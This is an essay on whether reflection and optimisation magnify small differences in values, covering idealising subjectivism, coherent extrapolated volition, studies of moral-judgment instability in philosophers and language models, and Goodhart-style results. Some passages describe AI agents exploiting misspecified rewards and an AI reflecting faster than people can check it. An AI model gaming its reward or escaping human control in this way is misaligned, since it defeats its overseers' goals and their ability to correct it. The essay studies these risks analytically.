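He criticises a view he calls idealising subjectivism, which he had long treated as his best guess about the nature of value. It holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, such as one who knew all the facts and had thought everything through. A person's extrapolated volition therefore sets the standard for what they should want now. The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values without assuming that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. For example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew this,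 he would stop caring about its happiness, so he is making a mistake by his own standards.

Reflection would be much less of a problem for an agent whose goal was written in one identifiable slot. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have entered "maximize paperclips!" in such a slot. They could make the robot vastly more knowledgeable and check that the slot still contained the same goal. Step 4 would not apply to this robot, since more reasoning would improve its methods without changing its goal. People have desires, habits and principles all mixed together, with no such slot. Today's AI systems are more like people, because developers train them on examples and cannot look up their aims in a line of code.

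Giving a person full information may not be a neutral way to idealise them, because no human brain could hold all the relevant facts. Carlsmith therefore imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something he can't explain to the original Joe. He says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The original Joe would prefer a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

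Under idealising subjectivism, the question is whether galaxy Joe still speaks for Joe, because values are not facts about the world that he could have discovered. If they were, he would be the better judge. Full information also doesn't settle conflicts between values. Alfred can learn from it that his puppy is a robot, but Giovanni already knows all the facts of his case, so it can't help him decide which of his intuitions to drop.

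One could instead let people choose the procedure they currently prefer, but they may be as divided about procedures as about everything else, and their preference could be mistaken. Someone might choose a procedure that permanently locks in his current beliefs, so that he never finds out they are false.

A third option is to use whatever procedure the idealised person would approve. This is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who the idealised person is. It also rules out very little. Suppose a novel turns almost every reader into an egoist, without containing any false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who reads it will become an egoist and be grateful, but if she doesn't read it, she will remain an altruist and be glad to have avoided it. Each procedure produces a person who approves of it. Carlsmith points out that even brainwashing can pass this test, if the victim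 ends up believing that he has learned the truth.

Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter either. If someone proposes that ten copies of a person think for a thousand years before each step, one can always ask why not a hundred copies and a billion years. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point choose what to value and whom to trust, and that a hypothetical self has only the authority they give it. A friend was distressed to think that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

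This attitude is reasonable for a person who can see where a procedure leads and then decline to follow it. But an AI reflecting at high speed may reach its conclusions before anyone has checked where its reflection is leading, and people can decline to follow those conclusions only if they still have control.

### Extrapolated volition and its reply to chaos

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) treats this problem as a question of AI design. It proposes that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had developed further together, and then act on the wishes that agree.

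In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can reasonably say that Fred wants box B. In a harder case from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which involves more than missing facts, someone wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motive is kindness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind.

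Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to go badly, and used three terms for how:

- Spread is the unpredictability of the result. A person might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can work out today.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person might not want the banana if he got it, and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily accept a short-distance conclusion, but he would need a long education to accept a medium-distance one, and a long-distance one would make no sense to him at all.

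By these measures Giovanni is muddled, his near tie creates spread, and galaxy Joe's mirrored machines are a long way off.

Yudkowsky's main answer to unpredictability was caution. He wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made. It should need broad agreement to steer people towards a narrow range of futures, but much less agreement to steer them away from one. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake today, but it may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely".

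An AI could test how fragile a conclusion is by repeating the extrapolation with slightly different assumptions. Moving each of Giovanni's original weights up or down by 0.02 gives eight combinations. He drops (b) in six, (a) in two and (c) in none. The AI could then rely on (c) and treat the other two as unsettled. For thresholds, this is a strong reply to step 4, because detectable sensitivity is a reason for caution and need not lead to disaster. The AI could test for path dependence in the same way, by changing the order of the arguments.

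However, the test detects only differences in the assumptions that someone thinks to vary, and all eight combinations share the rule of discarding the weakest intuition. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choice of an initial procedure might decide which of several stable end points humanity reached. He added that a bird singing outside their window might too, since "Life is chaotic, small things have large effects". He thought several different outcomes might all be good, in which case it would not matter much which one people got.

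He was also unsure about his own rules for caution. By the end of the essay, he had decided that requiring broad agreement might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes, and that the rules perhaps belonged in a later stage of the design. Leaving options open also has limits, because some decisions can't wait, and a system that suspends itself leaves what happens next to whoever acts after it.

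Someone could also inspect the result before it takes effect. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the extrapolated future and answer only yes or no. But he expected any much better future to contain something that would horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. The judge would have to decide whether the horrifying part was moral progress or a mistake, when it might look like either. The original Joe has the same problem when he judges galaxy Joe.

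### Would different minds end up agreeing?

If reflection tends to bring different starting points together, small differences between them don't matter much. The best reason to expect such convergence is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Mathematicians with very different intuitions end up accepting the same theorems. If good reasoning leads to moral truth in a similar way, a superintelligence's early mistakes, like Giovanni's, should disappear with further thought.

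Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but they doubt that it would make people do what is right. The true morality might be very far from anything people now want. If moral beliefs automatically motivate those who hold them, people who suspect this may avoid learning the truth. Otherwise, people might accept the truth and ignore it, as many already do when they agree that they ought to give more to charity. An AI could also accept moral truths without being motivated by them, so even proving moral realism would not guarantee that a superintelligence would behave well.

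Without realism, they see little reason to expect close agreement. Ethics has many free parameters, meaning questions that logic and evidence leave open. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted only to maximize happiness, would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and what kinds of brain produce it best. Methods of reflection have free parameters too, such as how much to value simplicity over intuition and how far to follow an argument away from one's present views.

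They also warn against reading too much into today's agreement. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose, so valuing them is little evidence of shared ultimate aims. Some agreement comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it while the US government was pressing the Church to give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

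Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual and logical errors, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think would reduce disagreement. They still expect people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting to reach different conclusions. Many people would also decline the advice. For example, someone may buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that after a million years of moral reflection he would spend the money on strangers.

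Their standard of agreement is very demanding, because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible. Two people who disagree about the best possible world might still agree on nearly every decision anyone faces this century. Carlsmith's answer to indeterminacy relies on this kind of partial agreement. He thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all of them would reject a plan, it is a mistake for him, even if they disagree about what to do instead. He also sees sense in idealising by small steps, in which each slightly wiser self approves the next, though this only postpones the hard choices.

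Some people go further and argue that one should always bet on convergence. If different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion, anyone who refuses to follow them misses out, and if they don't, nothing is lost by following one. But someone who is already sure that cruelty is wrong would lose a great deal by deferring to a procedure that ended in indifference to it. The bet makes more sense on questions where a person has no firm view, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people.

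### A dispute about a cruel ruler

In 2026, contributors to the online forum LessWrong debated a test case for convergence, in which an AI carries out the extrapolated wishes of one brutal ruler. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* defends the view in its title (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition). The post does not assume moral realism, and it predicts that most animals and most AI systems would end up with values very unlike human ones. But it argues that nearly all humans, including dictators, would want a world full of happy people if they had everything they needed and had thought about it for long enough.

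His main reason was that dictators do much of what they do to stay in power. They pay off cronies, crush rivals and rig elections because they would fall if they didn't, and a ruler with nothing to fear could stop. Dictators also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty like other people's. They might want to torture their enemies, but he argued that the harm would be limited unless they also wanted to create vast numbers of new victims, which would take an unusual kind of fanaticism.

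Other contributors replied that some people enjoy power over others for its own sake. A believer who lost his faith in God might still think that a just world needs a hell. A selfish ruler might not care about creating a great civilisation and just keep a small court to terrorise, so his world would contain about as much misery as happiness. One critic thought that giving Putin control of such an AI would be worse than human extinction. The original post put the chance that doing so would turn out well at more than 90 percent.

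Much of this disagreement concerns whether cruelty is a means or an end. An AI could satisfy a sadist without any victims if he only wants a certain feeling, but not if he wants there to be victims. One contributor contrasted watching films, which people stop doing when they no longer enjoy it, with looking after children, which parents keep doing even when it is miserable. He guessed that the desire to dominate is more like watching films, but said he would not bet the world on it.

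The order of events could matter as well. A ruler who learned more before he could edit his own mind might outgrow his hatreds, but if he could edit his mind first, he might protect them from anything he later learned. Optimists replied that this would be foolish when he had a superintelligent adviser to consult, but that assumes he would take its advice.

Nobody in the dispute could test these predictions. If the optimists are right, people who differ greatly today would end up with similar values, which is the opposite of hypersensitivity. If their critics are right, a single trait that survives reflection, such as a taste for cruelty, could ruin the outcome, but that is not a tiny difference in assumptions. Neither result would support step 4 in its strongest form. The writer's own comparison is more relevant to AI. He expected a current chatbot's values to end up worse than a dictator's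 if it reflected without human supervision, because he thought being human mattered more than being good.

### Could AI do the philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has long worried that AI will become good at science and engineering before it becomes good at philosophy. Developers can reward a model for code that runs or a proof that passes an automated check, but they have no such test for an argument about what is valuable. A model might learn to reason well about philosophy from its training text, then lose the ability when developers reward it for answers that people like. People might not notice, since they often fail to recognise good philosophy, or they might notice only after building the system, when stopping would be expensive.

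He therefore argues for work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. In a June 2026 podcast, Forethought asked him whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future, and whether a good future requires philosophers to converge or only requires well-designed institutions.

A reply to one of his online comments connects his worry to starting assumptions. Ethics may not be the only subject with free parameters. A reasoner also needs prior probabilities, its degrees of belief before it sees any evidence, and these may be partly a matter of choice. Suppose two reasoners give a claim prior probabilities of 50 percent and 1 percent. They then make ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by 1,024, so the first reasoner reaches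 99.9 percent and the second about 91 percent. Ten more such observations bring both above 99.9 percent. But philosophical questions often provide very little to observe, and with no observations the two reasoners stay at 50 percent and 1 percent, however intelligent they are.

Another reply was that this is just a case of alignment. An AI trying to do what its users meant by "good" would notice that it was weak at philosophy, try to improve, and avoid irreversible actions in the meantime. This is close to Yudkowsky's approach, and it fairly answers the fear that bad philosophy will cause early damage. It works less well if the users' meaning leaves the question open, because better philosophy then has nothing further to uncover.

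In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a more optimistic answer. He put the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He pointed out that evolution never selected people for philosophical ability, yet they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence. AI might do the same, and developers could also train it in philosophy.

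One of Bentham's Bulldog's proposals is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. As with any such process, each generation may pass on its errors. In a separate 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed Moorhouse's doubts that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

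He prefers a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics. If very different systems gave the same answer, people would have some reason to believe it.

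The plan should remove a lot of bad reasoning, but it can't set a parameter that doesn't affect the test results. Two systems could forecast elections equally well while one gave Giovanni's second intuition a weight of 0.49 and the other 0.51. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an AI that starts with the wrong moral intuitions might become more consistent but remain wrong. Agreement between systems is also weaker evidence if they all learned from the same human writing, because they may share its mistakes. It would be stronger evidence if developers had deliberately trained the systems on different texts and presented the arguments in different orders.

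Developers could also make an AI's conclusions look more stable than they are by rewarding only those that seem sensible. Forethought's podcast raised the concern that selecting against moral conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. In 1800, the same policy would have removed many moral conclusions that most people now accept. An AI trained this way would give steady, familiar answers, and no one would learn whether its reflection had converged or its trainers had stopped it early.

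## What has been measured about the stability of moral conclusions

Researchers have mostly studied short-term instability in moral judgments. They change something that should make no difference to a moral question, such as its wording or its place in a list, and count how many answers change. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people or AI systems with almost identical values diverge after reflecting for a long time.

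### Experiments on professional philosophers

In one version of the trolley problem, called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody flips a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, called Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. People usually judge pushing the hiker worse than flipping the switch.

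Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which trolley cases are presented affects professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In Push, someone saves five people by pushing one person in front of a trolley, and in Switch, by diverting the trolley toward one person. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 73 percent rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of those who saw Switch first.

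The order also seemed to influence which principles they accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than doing so as a side effect, so it could justify treating Push and Switch differently. Later in the questionnaire, 62 percent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, but only 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. This matters for step 4 because a principle applies to many other cases. If the order can change a judgment, and that judgment can change which principle someone accepts, a small difference can spread to those other cases.

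*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a follow-up with 497 philosophers and 921 academics from other fields. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), participants gave flipping the switch an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings of Push moved by only 0.3 points. The order of the cases affected philosophers as much as other academics, and the effect was no smaller for philosophers who specialised in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion.

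Half of the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. The extra thought did not reduce the effect of the order of the cases, though it did change some answers. In this group, 39 percent rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the others.

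The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent did after the opposite order. But the choice of scenario did affect answers about a different principle. Instead of Push, some participants saw a version called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Of the philosophers who saw Drop, 32 percent later said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who saw Push. The evidence that the way cases are presented affects which principles people endorse is therefore mixed.

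The order effects are a form of path dependence, but they are limited in size and occur over only a few minutes. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people who change their answer after seeing another case may simply have learned something from it. That explanation is less likely for the philosophers in the 2015 experiment, because 77 percent of them already knew the trolley problem. Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers' opinions are unstable and might change from one month to the next, but he doesn't think the order of two cases changes anyone's opinion permanently. Such instability would be closer to noise than to a difference that grows over time.

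Wording had a larger effect than order. Participants chose, for example, between a programme certain to save 200 of 800 people and one with a 25 percent chance of saving them all. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the descriptions gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79 percent chose it when they gave the number who would die. Other biases might be weaker. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) called the question of philosophers' expertise "anything but settled", because researchers had tested only a handful of effects on them.

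### What philosophers believe after years of thought

The PhilPapers surveys, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, cover a much longer period. In 2009, 931 philosophers answered 30 questions about their views. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers, 23 percent of those invited, answered between 50 and 100 questions.

Professional philosophers still disagreed about ethics when surveyed in 2020. Of those surveyed, 37 percent favoured virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology (which puts duties first) and 31 percent consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), with some choosing more than one. Sixty-two percent accepted moral realism, and 26 percent rejected it. They agreed more on some practical questions, such as abortion in the first three months, which 82 percent considered permissible.

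This disagreement counts against the idea that reflection quickly leads everyone to the same views, but it doesn't show that small differences grow, because philosophers start out with very different views. The agreement doesn't show convergence either, since philosophers who share a view may have held it before they studied philosophy.

The surveys also found little change over time. Among people who took both, the popularity of most positions shifted by less than 2 percentage points in eleven years, measured relative to the other answers to the same question. The largest shift was 5.9 points, towards not flipping the switch in the trolley problem. Consequentialism lost 4.0 points and virtue ethics gained 4.4.

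These are net changes. If a tenth of philosophers had moved from consequentialism to deontology and another tenth had moved the other way, the totals would not have changed. Detecting divergence would require finding philosophers who gave nearly the same answers in 2009 and measuring how far apart their answers were in 2020. Two surveys could show that they had moved apart, but not whether the gap had grown exponentially.

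### Language models and the wording of a question

Language models are easier to study than people, because a researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models had a stronger bias towards inaction than the people did.

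In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whichever action that favored. A model with this bias might say no when a man asks whether he should report a colleague, and say no again when he asks whether he should keep quiet. People did not show this bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both of the models' biases persisted in more natural dilemmas. A bias like this pushes answers in a constant direction and can decide a close case, but the experiments provide no evidence that its effect grows.

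Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 Reddit stories in which people asked whether they had been in the wrong. They altered the stories while trying to keep the moral conflict the same, and collected 129,156 verdicts from four models on who was at fault. On a smaller sample, they also changed how they asked for the verdict.

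| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to sway the model, such as what the narrator's friends thought | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Giving the story with no instructions | 55.0% |

Some of these flips are noise, since the models sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text. Three runs on the same story did not all agree in 8.3 percent of cases, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits had little effect beyond this. But a single new run on the unedited story would differ from the majority verdict less often than that, so the trivial edits may have had a small real effect.

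Many of the other flips look like threshold effects. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54 percent of the time, while verdicts that blamed only the other person flipped 8.9 percent of the time. Verdicts were also about twice as likely to flip on stories where the model was already inconsistent. In one close case, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

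*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two versions of a text can reasonably be read differently, different verdicts don't prove that a model has failed. A reader might well trust a neutral narrator more than someone defending himself. A change of verdict is harder to defend when only the position of the instructions has changed. Such sensitivity also makes single experiments unreliable. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* tested models on dilemmas about self-driving cars and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

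Developers can train some of this instability away, but the model's judgment may not improve. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to write moral arguments and rewarded it for the ones it judged best. Reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3 percent of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But the model still sided with the narrator about as often (44.0 percent of the time, down from 45.3) and accepted misleading framings slightly more often. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. A steady answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned its way to a sound conclusion.

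### Repeating a model's training

Small differences might also grow during training, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model's own answers affect what it learns next. Researchers can test this by repeating training with a new random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such comparisons are rare because training large models is expensive.

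*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models on five sequences of training with three seeds each, and measured their agreement with the positions of the US Democratic Party. The typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 on the agreement score, depending on the model and the training sequence. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave a smaller spread than training on example answers. The spread stayed smaller through later reinforcement learning for some models and measures, but not for others.

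So chance events in training can affect a model's stated values, but these results don't show a difference that keeps growing. Three seeds are too few to rule out rare runs that end with very different stated values.

### Longer reasoning and debate

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which is a little closer to reflection. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how they asked four such models for a verdict, 19.4 percent of verdicts flipped, about the same rate as for the ordinary models. Verdicts were less stable on dilemmas where the models rechecked their conclusions, but this doesn't show that rechecking causes instability, since hard dilemmas would lead to both more rechecking and less stable verdicts.

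*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closest to showing growing divergence. It compared how models reason about moral questions in different languages. Their emphasis on care stayed fairly similar throughout, but their emphasis on loyalty, authority and sanctity varied more between languages, particularly in the later steps of their reasoning. However, a change of language is not a tiny change in assumptions, and a single chain of thought is too short to show whether the differences would have kept growing.

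*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), which tested models on dilemmas that escalated over five steps, found more stability. Most models kept the same order of priorities, with care first and fairness second. Sanctity was the least stable value, and Claude's preference for it went from +0.02 to −0.083. A preference that starts so close to zero can easily change sign, so this looks like another threshold effect.

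*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that when models reached agreement through debate about who was to blame, they also cited more similar values. Baumgaertner and Lassiter similarly suggest that real communities agree because their members talk to one another. But the finding covers only debates that ended in agreement, and it doesn't show that the models would have converged if each had reflected alone.

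*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' moral reasoning was "broadly convergent" without the models debating each other. But this is weak evidence of convergence, since the models probably share much of their training text and developers train them to behave in similar ways.

### A test for sensitive dependence

With language models, an experiment to look for sensitive dependence could work as follows.

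1. Make two copies of a model and give each a written list of principles. Make one small change to one of the lists, for example by giving loyalty slightly more weight.
2. Let each copy reflect alone, in rounds. In each round, give both copies the same new cases and arguments in the same order, and let each revise its list and carry it into the next round.
3. After each round, ask both copies the same few thousand moral questions, several times each and with the options in both orders. The distance between the copies is the share of questions on which their usual answers differ.
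4. Repeat the whole procedure with pairs of copies that start with identical lists.

The identical pairs are the control. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies will soon write different sentences, and their verdicts may diverge too. If identical copies diverge as fast as altered ones, the cause is chance, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's random walk, rather than the change to the list. Researchers can easily underestimate this kind of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a different subject, reports that repeating the same training with new seeds gave results that varied about twice as much as the usual error bars would suggest.

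Repeating the experiment with a starting difference one-tenth as large would help to distinguish the possible explanations.

| Explanation | Distance as reflection continues | Effect of a starting difference one-tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Stays about the same | None |
| Thresholds | Jumps on a few questions, then levels off | About a tenth as many jumps |
| Random drift | Grows with the square root of time | Almost none |
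| Steady drift | Grows in proportion to time | Takes ten times as long to reach the same distance |
| Sensitive dependence | Doubles at regular intervals | Reaches the same distance about 3.3 doublings later |
| Convergence | Shrinks | Starts closer and still shrinks |

Researchers would test for path dependence by starting the copies with identical lists and varying the order of the arguments. If the copies settled into different views, the order would have affected the result even though the difference between them did not keep growing.

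The early rounds matter most for measuring how disagreement between two copies grows. Suppose the copies first differ on 1 percent of the questions. If that share doubles every round, it reaches 32 percent after five rounds and soon has to level off, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. If it grows by one percentage point a round, it reaches only 6 percent in the same time. An experiment that measured the copies only at the start and the end could easily confuse rapid early growth with a single large jump.

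Developers already use some of the methods this test would need. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) argues that training a model to criticise its own answers using written principles resembles the search for reflective equilibrium. But developers usually keep the principles fixed, and this test would have to let the model revise them.

### Whether the results would carry over to a superintelligence

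A far stronger AI might be more stable than people or present models. It could ask itself each question in many wordings and orders, and notice when its answers conflicted. Order already affects larger models' answers somewhat less. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked two models which of two arguments was better, then asked again with the arguments in the opposite order. Where people had only a weak preference, the smaller model changed its choice in 35.1 percent of pairs and the larger one in 16.6 percent. Where people had a strong preference, the figures were 22.7 and 2.6 percent.

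An AI's moral conclusions might also be less stable. Philosophers' opinions may change slowly partly because of habit, friends and colleagues, or reluctance to give up a published view, and an AI might have none of these restraints. If it reflected for the equivalent of thousands of years, small differences would have far more time to grow than they had in any of these experiments. Greater skill at argument could also help it find persuasive reasons for conclusions that people never consider. Its expertise might not remove a bias, since philosophers' training gave them no measurable protection against being influenced by the order of two familiar cases.

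Most of the models in these studies are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Researchers could run the paired test on several generations of models to see whether divergence becomes faster or slower as capability increases. Extending that trend to a superintelligence would still be a guess, but one based on a measured rate.

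## How strong optimisation magnifies small differences in values

Optimisation, like reflection, could magnify a small difference in values. Suppose two agents finish reflecting with almost the same values. They will agree about most everyday choices, where the options are few and familiar. But a superintelligence could optimise by considering far more options than people ever have and looking for the one that scores highest by its own values. If this search goes far enough, the worlds the two agents like best may have very little in common.

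### Leaving out a single value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human values reliably and in detail. In his best-known example, a mind has nearly all human values but never gets bored, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A third, which Yudkowsky wasn't sure is possible, makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He added that some values could be lost without ruining everything, but that there is more than one whose loss alone would leave the future worthless.

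Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not find endless repetition pointless, because it would lack any standard by which repetition is pointless. Curiosity is useful to almost any agent, but only while the agent might still find something better. After that, an efficient agent repeats the best thing it has found. People go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as an accident of evolution.

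These examples are persuasive because some values seem to multiply rather than add. If a future's worth were the sum of three equal parts, its variety, its enjoyment and its contact with reality, losing one would leave two-thirds, but if it were their product, losing one would leave nothing. However, each example removes a value entirely, so they tell us little about a mind that likes variety slightly less than people do. Yudkowsky's broader claim therefore needs a separate argument. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone had an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly.

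### What happens to the features nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when a robot's goal omits some of what a person cares about. The person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the features compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation reaches a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal, so the state would not be final.

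Their example is a service that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being start at 7 and the other two at 1, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As it shifts resources towards them, the total first rises to 20, when all four features stand at 5, and a designer who checked at that point would think the goal was working well. The total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

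The loss is limited here because nothing falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss is unlimited. Their first condition is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or bad on balance, for example because each extra unit of revenue is worth less or takes more to produce than the last. The second is that some feature left out of the objective can fall far enough. If that feature can fall without limit, so can the person's welfare.

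The theorem covers goals that ignore a feature but not goals that give it slightly the wrong weight, and the outcomes can differ greatly. If the recommender's goal includes all four features but gives diversity and well-being 10 percent too little weight, the recommender settles at a total of 19.97 out of a possible 20.

In other settings, a small misweighting is enough to do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward each time it reaches its goal, but then needs a long time to get back to where it can try again. A faulty reward function also gives it a twentieth of that reward for each step it spends at a useful stage along the way. If the goal yields 100 about once every 100 steps, pursuing it yields roughly 1 per step, while waiting at the useful stage yields 5. The agent therefore waits there forever instead of going on to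 the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave the unmentioned features as they are. Every gain by its own measure is then a real gain, but it is hard to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep updating the goal to mention whatever they currently care about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing, lets people change its goal, and doesn't transform the world faster than they can react. A mind running at 1000 times human speed could easily break the last condition.

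### Choosing by a nearly perfect measure

A goal can also mention everything and still contain small errors. Suppose that an agent has *n* options, each with a true value V, and can see only a score

U = V + X,

where X is an error unrelated to V. The agent picks the option with the highest score. Let V follow a normal curve, and measure it in standard deviations above the average option. If U and V have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the errors is about 0.14, a seventh of that of the true values.

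If the errors are normal too, the expected true value of the agent's pick is 0.99 times that of the best option available. This holds for any number of options, so searching harder never makes the pick worse. On this model, a tiny difference in values loses a tiny share of the attainable value, even if the agent is a superintelligence.

I now draw the errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are much more common. I scale it so that the errors have the same standard deviation as before, which keeps the correlation at 0.99. Some of the results below are approximate.

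| Options | Best true value available | Pick with normal errors | Pick with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.21 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.81 | 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.03 | 0.04 |

With a thousand options, the heavy-tailed errors hardly matter. With a million, the agent gets about 9 percent of the attainable value, and with a billion it does barely better than choosing at random. This is because the largest of a million heavy-tailed errors is typically 60 or more standard deviations above average, compared with about 5 for normal errors, so the option with the highest score is almost always an ordinary one with an extremely large error.

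*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The results concern an agent that accepts only options scoring above some threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavy tails, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the tails are light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

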